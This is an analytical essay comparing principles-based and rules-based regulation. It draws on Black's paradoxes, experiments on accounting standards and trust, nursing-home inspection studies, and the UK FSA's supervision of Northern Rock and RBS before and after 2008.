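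The regulator now has, in effect, a bright-line rule on how long claims can take, though it never decided to make one. An insurer that takes 19 days to pay for a broken window is safe, while one that takes 30 days to investigate a suspicious fire has to justify the delay.

Schwarcz (2009) argues in *The 'Principles' Paradox* that people who face unpredictable liability tend to adopt the most conservative reading of a principle, especially if they are rich enough to be worth suing. They end up behaving as if they were subject to an unintended rule. Black builds on this with what she calls the compliance paradox, in which principles allow firms to comply in different ways but firms may respond with conservative or uniform behaviour.

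Officials also help harden principles into rules. A fixed interpretation saves supervisors from thinking through every case and helps them treat firms consistently. Sometimes a regulator has also made a policy decision about what it will accept without putting it in the text. Black cites the legal theorist Frederick Schauer's observation that regulators tend to make strict rules more flexible and vague principles more precise. Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, named the second tendency "rulification". If both tendencies are common, rules and principles will be more alike in practice than on paper.

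American trust law provides an older example. In *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, Gordon asks how a rule whose name suggests wisdom and good judgment came to constrain investment.

### How good is the evidence for the drift?

Good evidence shows that firms ask for more guidance. In 2008 the UK's National Audit Office reviewed the five largest British regulators and reported that many businesses seemed to want inspectors to act partly as consultants and managers. But Black cites the review to show that regulators that apply detailed rules face the same demand, so principles cannot be its only cause.

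Regulators may also find it hard to refuse firms more detailed guidance. In a 2007 case, Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against the FSA might expect the regulator to tell firms fairly precisely what conduct it required, even where it had no detailed rule.

In one documented case, officials gave an open requirement of the AIM market a specific meaning by applying an unwritten 10% threshold for shares available to the public. Black adds that such understandings can break down when outsiders arrive who do not share them. AIM's 2007 restatement of its rules made some of these understandings explicit because the community that had relied on them was changing.

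Her evidence that firms treat guidance as binding is thinner. She describes compliance staff and lawyers poring over every speech by an FSA official for hints of a change in approach, worried that they had missed something. This is plausible, and it also suggests that publishing more guidance can make firms less certain. But she does not say how many firms followed guidance as if it were law, or how often doing so led them to treat customers worse.

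The step involving consultants is the weakest, as Black more or less admits. She reports an "arms race" in which financial firms bought increasingly expensive compliance models to satisfy an FSA initiative on treating customers fairly, but she calls the evidence anecdotal and says that no detailed research yet existed on how firms were carrying out the initiative. She shows that consultants were selling such services, partly by citing advertisements she found in a quick internet search, but says only that it is "reasonable to suggest" that they made firms' systems more alike.

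Black has better evidence from other fields. In a 2007 book, Power traced how consultants spread one American framework for internal controls until it became the defining method of risk management in companies and public bodies. In their study of global business regulation, John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos found that consultants sold ready-made models to different regulators, who sometimes adopted them unchanged. These studies make it more likely that firms copied one another's systems but, as Black reports them, do not show that the copied systems were overcautious.

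Schwarcz's examples come from areas where courts decide what the law means. Black sees no reason for the paradox to disappear when regulators decide, and suspects it might get worse, because lawyers find regulators' reasoning harder to predict. Courts have centuries of established methods for interpreting words, while regulators reason from purposes and consequences. Regulators also do not always feel bound by their earlier decisions, and may take action against one firm partly to send a message to others. This is a good argument for expecting more caution, but it is not empirical evidence.

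### Treating compliance as a bet

Interpretive risk can also give firms a respectable way to do less. If nobody can be sure what a principle requires, compliance staff have to decide how much risk of a breach to accept, and breaking the principle becomes one of the firm's options. According to Black, who cites Deloitte's 2007 advice on principles-based regulation, leading consultancies advised clients to weigh the cost of compliance against the risk of falling short. The same advice included a warning that a firm willing to accept very little compliance risk could end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook.

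Black calls this the ethical paradox. A duty to treat customers fairly encourages managers to ask what would be right, but a firm that is managing interpretive risk may ask only whether it is likely to get away with something. Departments can also leave responsibility to each other. Compliance staff say that they only advise and that the business "owns" the risk. If the business relies on their review, nobody has made an ethical judgment.

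The philosopher Shiffrin (2010) is more hopeful, arguing that the apparent vagueness of standards is often a virtue because it can prompt citizens to deliberate morally and engage with the law. Someone who cannot look up the answer has to think about what she owes other people. This kind of deliberation seems most likely when managers make the decision themselves, and less likely when a firm pays specialists to estimate the chance of a penalty.

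It is still unclear whether principles make ethical behaviour in firms better or worse. Black acknowledges that detailed rules raise the same worries about risk management, but she suspects that principles may increase the danger, because firms depend more on the judgment of their legal and compliance staff and may run a higher risk of a breach.

Those staff may also be too weak to object, which Black calls the internal management paradox. She cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions called their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance a significant hurdle. Over 40% said their systems for managing operational risk, including legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk. The survey suggests that many firms were not ready for the work principles would give them. Black also says extensive studies of internal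 compliance have found the form of the rules irrelevant to whether firms develop effective systems. According to her footnote, however, the studies never discuss the form of the rules, so they support the claim only by implication.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US insurance regulators, warned in 2007 that companies could also exploit ambiguities in principles in court, to the disadvantage of consumers.

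### When leniency and safe harbours help

Black explains that a regulator can reduce interpretive risk by issuing guidance, which makes firms less likely to misread a principle, or by penalising them less severely when they do. She thinks principles will not survive a regime that punishes every minor breach, because firms will demand detailed rules.

In the model, guidance that reduced the standard deviation from £3 million to £1 million would cut spending from £14.2 million to £12.0 million, but it could also start the drift towards an unwritten rule. Lowering the penalty could instead make the firm stop spending. With the standard deviation at £3 million, a cut from £20 million to £17 million reduces spending only slightly, to £13.8 million, but a cut to £15 million reduces it to zero.

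Leniency therefore works best when officials can distinguish a firm that tried to comply from one that did nothing. Schwarcz thinks his paradox arises unless the law protects people who exercise judgment in good faith. The FSA's Principles offered some such protection, because the FSA had to show that a firm was at fault in some way and customers could not sue a firm for breaching a Principle. Even so, a firm that relies on good faith will want to be able to prove it, which gives managers a reason to keep records.

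A safe harbour is a guarantee that officials will not penalise a firm that takes specified steps. If the regulator in the example promised not to penalise any firm that spent at least £12 million, a firm that would otherwise spend £14.2 million would spend £12 million. The guarantee would remove the excess caution by giving the firm a fixed target, so the principle would work like a rule set at £12 million.

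The FSA tried to avoid this by "confirming" guidance that industry bodies had written. It said that firms could use the guidance as a "shield" against enforcement, although not as a formal safe harbour, and that it would not use the guidance as a "sword" against firms that departed from it. In theory, firms were still free to find a better method, but a firm that used its own method lost the guidance's protection, so a cautious compliance officer still had good reason to follow the guidance.

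Another possibility is to forbid officials from turning a principle into a fixed rule. Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* examines how the US Supreme Court has done this with lower courts. A regulator could similarly instruct its supervisors not to treat any one method as compulsory, though firms might be reluctant to test whether supervisors would accept another.

Being too lenient also has costs. Black describes an enforcement paradox in which a regulator has to enforce principles to make them credible, but enforcing them too harshly drives firms back towards detailed rules. She draws on the regulatory scholar Christine Parker's idea of a "compliance trap", in which firms contest tough enforcement and a regulator without enough political support softens its approach to avoid the conflict. Principles may be especially vulnerable to this because the regulator needs firms to accept its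 view of what the principles mean. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford warns of the risks of using principles without an effective regulatory presence, but she does not think regulators should respond by rushing into more rules.

Black argues, as a final paradox, that principles can help to build trust between firms and the regulator but cannot work unless a good deal of it already exists. Firms have to trust the regulator to apply principles predictably, and the regulator has to trust firms to aim for more than minimal compliance. A regulator that takes over an industry after a scandal will probably have very little of this trust, and Black notes that political support tends to swing towards detailed, prescriptive rules at such times.

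## What do experiments and statistical comparisons show?

Most of the arguments so far rest on case studies, interviews and economic models. Researchers have tested some of them, but the UK government found only limited systematic empirical work on rules-based and goals-based regulation. It also found that regulators rarely use either approach in a pure form, which makes the two hard to compare cleanly outside a laboratory.

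### How accountants classify a lease

Much of the experimental work concerns accounting, where researchers can give people the same transaction and vary only the standard. The transaction is often a lease. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it. The company looks stronger if accountants don't treat the lease as a purchase, because the debt then stays off its balance sheet. A precise standard might set the threshold for a purchase at 75% of the machine's life, so that a lease for 74% stays off the balance sheet. Under an imprecise standard, accountants might have to judge whether the company has taken on most of the benefits and risks of ownership.

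Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked people who prepare company accounts to classify a lease when they had a short-term incentive to make the figures look better. Those who applied an imprecise standard were significantly less likely to report aggressively than those who applied a precise one. Their answers afterwards suggested that they worried about justifying their choice to regulators. So the risk that a regulator will interpret a standard differently can discourage evasion, at least among people who expect someone to question them.

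Other experiments point the same way. Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, found more aggressive choices under rules among 96 senior accounting students, when the students had a motive to make them. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, describe two more:

- Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company had to include another company in its group accounts. Marginally more of them left it out under rules.
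- Peytcheva (2018) showed people a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit and rewarded them for choosing the rabbit. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was fairly clear. When it was ambiguous, fewer people chose the rabbit under principles than under rules.

But Hunter and colleagues found that the effect can reverse. They gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers, over half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and whether incentives rewarded short-term or long-term performance. With short-term incentives, they got the same result as Agoglia and colleagues. With long-term incentives, the preparers' choices led to lower current income under the precise standard than under the imprecise one.

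One explanation is that a precise rule helps people justify whichever figure suits them. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit wants to report more profit now, while one paid for later results may prefer to hold some back. If this is right, the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, and neither type of standard reliably leads to more honest reporting.

The type of auditor also matters. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet and studied the combined effect of the type of standard and the type of auditor. The distinction between standard and auditor resembles Black's distinction between a rulebook and how officials apply it.

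All these participants were responding to invented cases, but real companies have behaved similarly. Hunter and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of an American standard that moved certain leases onto the balance sheet. Companies that had relied heavily on those leases then reported significantly fewer of them and more of the kind that stayed off the balance sheet. This shows that companies rearrange their affairs around a precise rule, but not what they would have done under a principle.

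### Ambiguity, self-interest and trust

Experiments outside accounting offer less support for principles. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants did not know how other people behaved. Their effects differed once participants had this information, and norms of non-compliance influenced people much more than norms of compliance. In a second experiment, they found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest. The form of a law may therefore matter little until people have a reason to exploit it, such as seeing competitors get away with a breach.

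Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*. They argue that ambiguous rules leave people room to bend them in their own interest.

This seems to contradict the lease experiments, in which vagueness made people more careful. The results may differ because accountants expect auditors and regulators to challenge them. People can use an ambiguous rule as an excuse when nobody is likely to check, but it worries them when they expect a challenge. Calfee and Craswell's model also predicts that uncertainty can make firms either more or less careful. However, the lease experiments did not test the model's prediction of a sudden switch from excess caution to doing nothing, because they did not vary the penalty.

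People can also comply with instructions without doing good work. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) asked people to edit a document. They varied how detailed the instructions were, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether someone would review the work. Detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones, in a task where people needed information and guidance. The researchers had expected detail combined with monitoring to increase compliance but harm performance and trust. The finding on detailed instructions favours rules, provided that the person who writes them knows what good work involves.

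*Trust, Reciprocity, and Rules*, by Rietz, Schniter and colleagues, reports an experiment with a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, the amount grows, and the second player decides how much to return. When the researchers imposed a minimum standard to prevent the worst betrayals, players trusted each other less and returned favours less, which left them worse off overall. A sufficiently strict minimum restored the lost money but not the trust. This fits Black's worry that principles need trust to work, and suggests that a regulator could damage that trust by adding rules. However, the experiment studied pairs of strangers in a laboratory, whose relationship is very different from that between a regulator and a large company.

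### Whether nursing-home inspectors agree

If principles are too vague to apply consistently, two inspectors who visit the same business should often disagree. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) tested this in nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards, such as a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. In the United States, most inspectors had to check over a thousand federal and state requirements.

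In Australia, researchers sent an independent rater into 50 nursing homes at the same time as the government's team. The rater and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each then rated the home on every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their ratings for "homelike environment" matched in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they discussed them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared the overall results with those of three earlier American studies.

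| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 50 | None | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

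The Australian and American figures are far apart, but they measure different things. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 rules. Each cites 20 breaches, and five of these are the same. The teams agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%, because both pass the home on 465 and both cite the same five. But they cite 35 different rules between them, and agree on only five of those, or 14%. They also give the home the same total score. A researcher could therefore report high or low consistency for the same two inspections, depending on the measure used.

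Differences in the measure probably don't explain everything. In Wisconsin, the state inspectors found three breaches at the middle level of seriousness and the federal team found 28. In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many deficiencies as the first, although the home had already had a chance to start correcting them. The Wisconsin project's pilot study had found that professionals could rate care fairly consistently with just 11 criteria (a reliability of 0.78). This evidence is useful because it comes from the same country, and it suggests the number of requirements contributed to the problem.

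The researchers observed 103 inspections and found that American inspectors could not remember a thousand requirements, so they relied on a familiar few. One said that they used about 10% of the state regulations repeatedly. A team would find a problem, look for a rule to cite, and then mark the remaining rules as met without considering them. An inspector who wanted to be lenient could choose a rule with no real consequences, while a stricter one could cite the same conduct under a rule the home had broken before. The long rulebook therefore gave inspectors more discretion, though it was meant to limit it.

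Australian inspection teams had few enough standards to discuss each one, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. The managers also seemed to understand what the standards meant. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the official ratings 92% of the time on average. This is reassuring about interpretive risk, although the directors rated their homes soon after an official visit and may have learned what the inspectors thought. Some 93% of directors in Australia had also taken a course on the standards. The standards were clear to them partly because the government, the industry and consumer groups had worked so hard to agree on them.

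The American observations include some of the best evidence of box-ticking. Inspectors measured a home's activities programme by counting the residents who took part. Administrators could raise the count by wheeling in sleeping residents, even though this made the activities worse for everyone else. Administrators also told the researchers they could create records to match whatever inspectors were going to check. The study does not show how many homes did this, or whether they would have behaved better under broad standards.

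Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their samples were small, that every study had design flaws and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true". They also found signs of serious inconsistency between Australian states, which their main test could not detect because each comparison took place within one state.

Inspectors can also be consistent without being accurate. American inspectors had to observe staff giving out medicines, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not do this on their initial visits, so they consistently missed such errors. The researchers recommended that Australia adopt some of the American checks, such as systematic observation of treatments. A broad standard can work well for judging whether residents have a decent life, but finding a danger that neither residents nor managers have noticed may require a specific procedure.

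### Planning requirements and toxic releases

During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based laws on toxic chemicals, which required plants to plan how to reduce risk. Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those subject to these laws with those that were not. She found larger reductions in toxic releases and more pollution prevention where the laws applied. A grant from the US Environmental Protection Agency supported the study.

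This is the largest of the comparisons, and it gives a reason to think that planning requirements can produce more than paperwork. But it compares having such a law with having none, so it does not show whether a plant would have done better with a planning duty or a fixed limit on emissions. The gains may also fade, since a plant planning for the first time will probably find the cheapest improvements first.

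The data come from the plants' own reports, which is a reason for caution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that monitoring could increase or decrease reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that wants to look good may reduce its emissions or just its estimates. Bennear also examined whether plants reported fewer chemicals, a sensible check because a plant can sometimes avoid reporting a chemical by using slightly less of it.

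### Lawsuits and over-caution

Schwarcz's paradox assumes that people who apply principles have good reason to fear liability. Some accountants think that detailed rules protect a company that follows them, while others think that they help plaintiffs prove a violation. In *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) studied securities class actions, in which groups of investors sue a company. They found fewer lawsuits where standards were more rules-based, but no relationship between the type of standard and the outcome of a lawsuit.

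This is a correlation, and legislators and standard-setters do not choose between rules and principles at random. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler warned in a later paper, *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in US GAAP*, that standards emerge from market and political forces and that the effect of detailed rules is hard to separate from that of complex transactions. If standard-setters write detailed rules for the subjects that cause the most trouble, the comparison could even understate the protection rules give.

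More recent work by the same three researchers and a colleague suggests the opposite. Fair value accounting requires a company to estimate what an asset would sell for today, which can take a lot of judgment. In *Fair value accounting standards and securities litigation*, Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this discretion leads to lawsuits because plaintiffs can second-guess managers. They concluded that fair value carries relatively low litigation risk. Yet managers, investors and auditors were all concerned about the risk, according to Mergenthaler's (2022) summary of the research.

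Lawsuits may be rare because managers overestimate the risk and take precautions that nobody would have punished them for omitting, or because their caution prevents lawsuits. Counting lawsuits does not show which explanation is right. A researcher would need to know what the managers would have reported without that fear, and whether their caution made the accounts more accurate.

Some evidence supports one step in the drift from principles to unwritten rules. Boyle asked 191 managers to evaluate auditors who justified a proposed correction by citing either industry norms or their own professional judgment. The managers found industry norms more credible. This helps explain why a firm would copy its competitors when a principle is unclear, but it does not show that the common practice is too cautious.

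### Applying the results to rare disasters

The claim about evasion is the best tested, and the results depend heavily on incentives and on who is checking. Researchers have observed box-ticking but have not measured how much of it detailed rules cause. The evidence on over-caution is indirect. None of these studies measured defensive compliance itself, which would require comparing how much a precaution reduces the hazard with how much it protects the person who chose it.

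The results about accountants may apply in part to any professional who works under a numerical limit. A plant manager paid for this year's output has much the same reason to exploit a limit as a finance director paid for this year's profit. The nursing-home study also gives a general reason to avoid setting more requirements than inspectors can consider. But the accountants already knew what they were trying to measure, and the inspectors could talk to residents every day. People who manage a rare hazard may not know which measures matter, and they learn little from years without an accident.

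Researchers would find it very hard to settle the question by counting disasters. Suppose a type of plant has one disaster in every 1,000 plant-years under rules and half as many under principles. With 100 plants under each system for ten years, the plants under rules have a 37% chance of having no disasters, and the plants under principles have a 39% chance of having at least one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 46,000 plant-years under each system, or about 460 years with the same 200 plants.

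Because disasters are rare, researchers have to rely on more frequent events, such as small leaks, near misses or failed inspections. These can be informative if they share causes with disasters. But a company can also lower its recorded number of near misses by discouraging staff from reporting them. A manager who has never seen a disaster may also find it much easier to tell which precautions will protect his job than which will prevent a disaster.

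## What was the FSA's principles-based approach, and did it cause the failures of 2008?

Banking crises are too rare for a statistical comparison of rules and principles. But the British bank failures of 2007 and 2008 left an unusually full record of how one principles-based regulator worked. The FSA supervised most of Britain's financial industry, from insurance brokers to global banks. After Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed under its supervision, many people blamed its principles-based approach.

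### The Principles and the 2007 paper

Most of the FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses were a single sentence long. One required a firm to treat its customers fairly, and another required it to maintain adequate financial resources. Officials used the Principles to interpret the thousands of pages of rules and guidance beneath them. European law required much of this detail, so the FSA could not simply discard it.

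In April 2007 the FSA published *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, a plan to rely more on principles and high-level rules. Black summarises its four main reasons:

- Detailed rules had not prevented misconduct, such as the misselling of financial products to the public.
- Requirements about outcomes cope better with a rapidly changing market than prescriptive rules do.
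- Senior managers and small firms can understand principles more easily than a mass of detailed requirements.
- A large volume of rules can lead firms to follow the letter of the rules rather than their purpose.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the requirements that failed to prevent the pensions scandal were already broad.

The FSA cut a lot of detail from its rules. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reported that the new rulebook on firms' dealings with customers would be about half as long as the old one. The FSA kept detail where European directives required it or where it saw no other practical way to protect consumers. It also cut its money-laundering rules to two pages, although Black points out that the old ones had mainly repeated legislation and industry guidance. As part of the same programme, the FSA promised to treat industry guidance as a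 "shield" and not a "sword".

Some firms were unsure what the FSA wanted in return for this flexibility. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel said in *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* that, in its 2006 survey, the industry had called for a clearer explanation of the term "principles-based regulation" and of what the FSA expected.

The FSA also offered possible reductions in supervision and capital requirements to firms that it considered well controlled and managed, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything, so this offer affected the safety of firms as well as their treatment of customers.

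### How the label became tied to a light touch

London and New York were competing hard for international financial business at the time. Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in this contest, because it let politicians promise good results without undue cost to business. Ford observes that Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, tended to praise the FSA's approach for reducing the burden on firms and said less about the oversight it was supposed to provide.

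A regulator has a light touch if its officials intervene little, whether they apply principles or rules. Politicians who defended the light touch did not always mention principles. In his first speech as minister for the City, Ed Balls said that nothing should endanger a "light touch, risk-based regulatory regime". Risk-based regulators concentrate on the firms and activities that seem most dangerous. Hoban quoted Balls's words against him in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury* in 2011, when Hoban was a minister and Balls was in opposition.

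### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA was much more intrusive about sales to the public. Its Treating Customers Fairly initiative relied almost entirely on the sixth Principle. Black notes that "customers" in this Principle meant only retail customers, so the initiative did not cover the dealings of large financial institutions with each other. It worked like this:

1. The FSA set six outcomes that firms had to deliver, such as suitable advice.
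2. Firms had to show that they achieved these outcomes at every stage, from designing a product and paying sales staff to dealing with customers after the sale.
3. They had to produce management information (regular internal figures and reports) as evidence.
4. They had to check their sales teams through mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers.

Suppose a bank pays its staff a large bonus for every insurance policy they sell. Even if its leaflets are accurate and its staff follow the script, officials could ask whether the bonus led staff to sell policies to people who did not need them. A detailed rule about leaflets would not cover the bonus.

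Firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA replied that customers often cannot judge a complicated financial product, so they may be happy with one that is wrong for them. A firm worried about blame would like the surveys because they are easy to collect and look good in a file, but they are poor evidence of harm that customers have not noticed yet.

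The FSA also became more willing to punish firms under the Principles. Its first chairman and chief executive had reassured firms that it would not take action over a breach of a Principle alone, but 30% of its enforcement actions relied solely on Principles in 2006/07 and 44% in 2007/08, according to figures Black took from its annual reports. The FSA clearly treated its Principles as binding, though two years of figures do not establish a long trend, and a share can rise just because other cases become rarer.

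The FSA had also begun to punish individuals. In May 2008 it fined the chief executive of Land of Leather, a furniture retailer, £14,000 for allowing untrained staff to sell payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers a borrower's repayments if they cannot work. The company paid £210,000.

Black thinks politics helps to explain why the FSA could be so intrusive with retail firms but not with the big banks. Misselling had a long history, and its victims were voters. Retail firms also could not easily move abroad to escape strict supervision, while politicians feared that international banks would.

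### Northern Rock and RBS

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings.

The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock and published their findings in March 2008. Officials were supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis to spot new risks. Black recounts that in practice their monitoring was remote and ad hoc, and that the rest of the FSA assumed far more was going on. The regulator had made the same mistake as a firm that trusts its own paperwork.

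Ford also reports the audit's findings that the FSA had too few staff supervising the bank, that those staff changed very often, and that they had little direct contact with its executives. The division responsible for large retail groups lost about twenty people between 2004 and 2008, even though it also had to work on new international capital rules and Treating Customers Fairly. None of these problems came from how a requirement was worded.

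Hector Sants, who had become chief executive in summer 2007, at first kept the "principles-based" label. *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, says he told retail firms that the FSA would stick to its principles-based agenda despite Northern Rock. In April 2008 the FSA launched a programme to improve its supervision. That October RBS failed too, and the government put £45.5 billion into the bank to prevent its collapse.

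Lord Turner, who had become the FSA's chairman in September 2008, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009 that regulators had believed markets corrected themselves and managers were best placed to handle their own firms' risks. They therefore checked that a bank had the right processes and systems, and left the big decisions to its managers. He also said that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive, and that nobody had pressed it to look harder at banks' business models. The committee concluded in its report *Banking Crisis* that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks.

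### Dropping the label

On 12 March 2009 Sants announced a change of approach. In extracts published by the law firm Katten, he said that people had misunderstood the phrase "principles-based" and that "outcomes-focused regulation" would be a better description. He also said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

Under the new "intensive supervision", officials would judge senior managers' decisions and intervene if those decisions seemed likely to cause harm. Sants planned to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists, an increase of 30%. But he said that the FSA had adapted its old approach, not "jettisoned" it, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*, another Risk.net report. He also warned that officials would sometimes judge wrongly and that too much intervention would stifle innovation.

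The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009) followed six days later. The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009) lists the three underlying causes of the crisis that Turner identified: economic imbalances between countries, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in the main rules on banks' capital and liquidity (their ability to pay what they owe when it is due). Turner attributed all three to an exaggerated faith in self-correcting markets. Ford notes that Turner barely mentioned principles-based regulation.

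The FSA then changed how it supervised large firms. Until the crisis, officials had mostly checked candidates for senior posts for criminal convictions, including driving offences. Between October 2008 and January 2010, they interviewed 332 candidates about their competence and rejected 25. *Intensive Supervision, delivering the best outcomes* (Sants, 2009), a speech given in November, describes the FSA forcing some banks to limit price competition for deposits and blocking some new entrants. Sants had argued in March that mystery shopping and branch visits were a better use of resources than detailed reviews of management information. This suggests that the reports firms had produced for Treating Customers Fairly were less useful than direct tests.

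The FSA went from trusting bank managers to questioning their judgement, but the eleven Principles stayed in place throughout and the character of the rulebook barely changed.

### The RBS report and the end of the FSA

The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that Northern Rock's supervisors had not done what the FSA's approach required, whereas RBS's supervisors had followed the approach, with one exception, but the approach itself was flawed. The FSA's senior managers had deliberately given liquidity a low priority. They had also assumed that prudential supervision, which deals with whether firms are financially sound, mattered less than making sure banks treated customers fairly.

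Turner also had to explain why the FSA had punished none of RBS's top managers. In 2007 RBS had taken part in a huge takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which contributed significantly to RBS's failure. ABN AMRO had given RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information, and RBS had mostly failed to get any more non-public information. The FSA's lawyers saw almost no chance of winning a case over this limited investigation, because no code or standard specified how much a buyer should investigate, and RBS had done about as much as was typical in a contested takeover.

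The FSA had been able to punish Citigroup's unusual bond trades under its Principles, but the RBS directors had done something much more ordinary, and a tribunal would have judged them by what seemed reasonable at the time. This was a serious limit on what principles could do, because an executive who copies common practice is fairly safe from punishment even if the practice is reckless.

Turner suggested several ways to make bankers more cautious. One was to ban the directors of a failed bank from senior jobs in finance unless they could show that they had identified the causes of failure and argued against them. This would give directors a strong reason to challenge bad decisions, but it would also encourage defensive compliance. A cautious director could have his objections recorded in the minutes of every meeting and then let the decisions go ahead.

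By then the government had decided to break up the FSA. City A.M.'s *FSA boss Hector Sants threatens jail sentences for rule-breaking City firms* reported that Sants had called an earlier Conservative plan to do this a "return to the dark ages". In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over most of the FSA's other work. Turner thought that a regulator with both jobs tended to neglect prudential risks in calm periods. He expected a separate prudential body to keep watching banks even when most people thought the danger was low.

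### The case for blaming principles

Officials who let a firm decide how to meet a principle may conclude that they should leave its business decisions alone too. They then have little to examine except its internal systems. For example, a bank might make 25-year loans and fund them with three-month borrowing. A supervisor might ask whether it has a risk committee that meets every month and reports to the board. The bank could answer yes and still collapse if its lenders refused to renew the three-month loans.

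This is close to what Turner described, and it is an easy system for a defensive bank to satisfy.

Critics can also point to the FSA's 2007 offer of lower capital requirements for well-controlled firms. If officials judged control mainly by a firm's systems, they might have let a bank with impressive paperwork hold less capital, which would have made it less safe.

Ford accepts part of this criticism, although she defends principles. She thinks one of their main advantages in fast-moving markets is that firms, which have the best information, can work out the details themselves. But before the crisis, regulators in several countries let banks use their own models to decide how much capital they needed, and hardly checked the results. The banks misjudged the risks badly, and some firms designed products partly to avoid regulation.

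### Why principles are an incomplete explanation

The FSA published its 2007 paper too late for it to explain much of the 2008 failures. Turner thought the factors that made RBS's failure almost inevitable were in place by early autumn 2007, only a few months later. John Tiner, then the FSA's chief executive, said in April 2007 that the FSA had been moving towards principles for two years. But his examples, quoted in Langton (2007), *FSA sets out future of regulation*, were the new conduct-of-business rules, Treating Customers Fairly, and a project to make wholesale-market contracts more certain. None of them concerned how much capital or liquidity a bank should have.

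The FSA's deference to managers also came from the Act of Parliament that gave the regulator its powers. The Act required the FSA to have regard to the responsibilities of the people who ran financial firms. Black describes how the FSA increasingly used this provision to justify staying out of business decisions.

Officials made little use of the Principles when they assessed the risks that banks posed. The FSA had developed its risk-based system at about the same time as the Principles, but in a separate part of the organisation. Someone from the Securities and Investments Board led one project, and someone from the Bank of England led the other. The system measured threats to the FSA's four statutory objectives, and its risk indicators were not based on the Principles. Officials generally turned to the Principles only after something had gone wrong and they were considering punishment.

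Banks also had to meet numerical capital requirements, and these failed too. Basel III, the international standard agreed after the crisis, requires a bank like RBS to hold enough high-quality capital to absorb losses of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The FSA's review team estimated that, on the same definition, RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007. According to the FSA's report, the new standard would have stopped RBS from paying dividends at any time from 2005 and from bidding for ABN AMRO.

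A stricter numerical rule would therefore probably have helped more than another principle. But regulators around the world had thought the old capital rules were sophisticated and appropriate, and they agreed on stricter ones only after the crisis. The old rules were also only partly rules-based, because a bank could meet a fixed minimum partly by using its own model to calculate its risks.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with the United States. Ford argues that the American system, usually described as rules-based, did no better than the British one. She cites a voluntary programme under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw five large investment firms. The division responsible had seven staff for the job and completed no inspections of the firms in the eighteen months before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed. This is good evidence that weak supervision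 is dangerous, but it tells us little about how well detailed rules work, because the programme allowed firms to rely on their own risk models.

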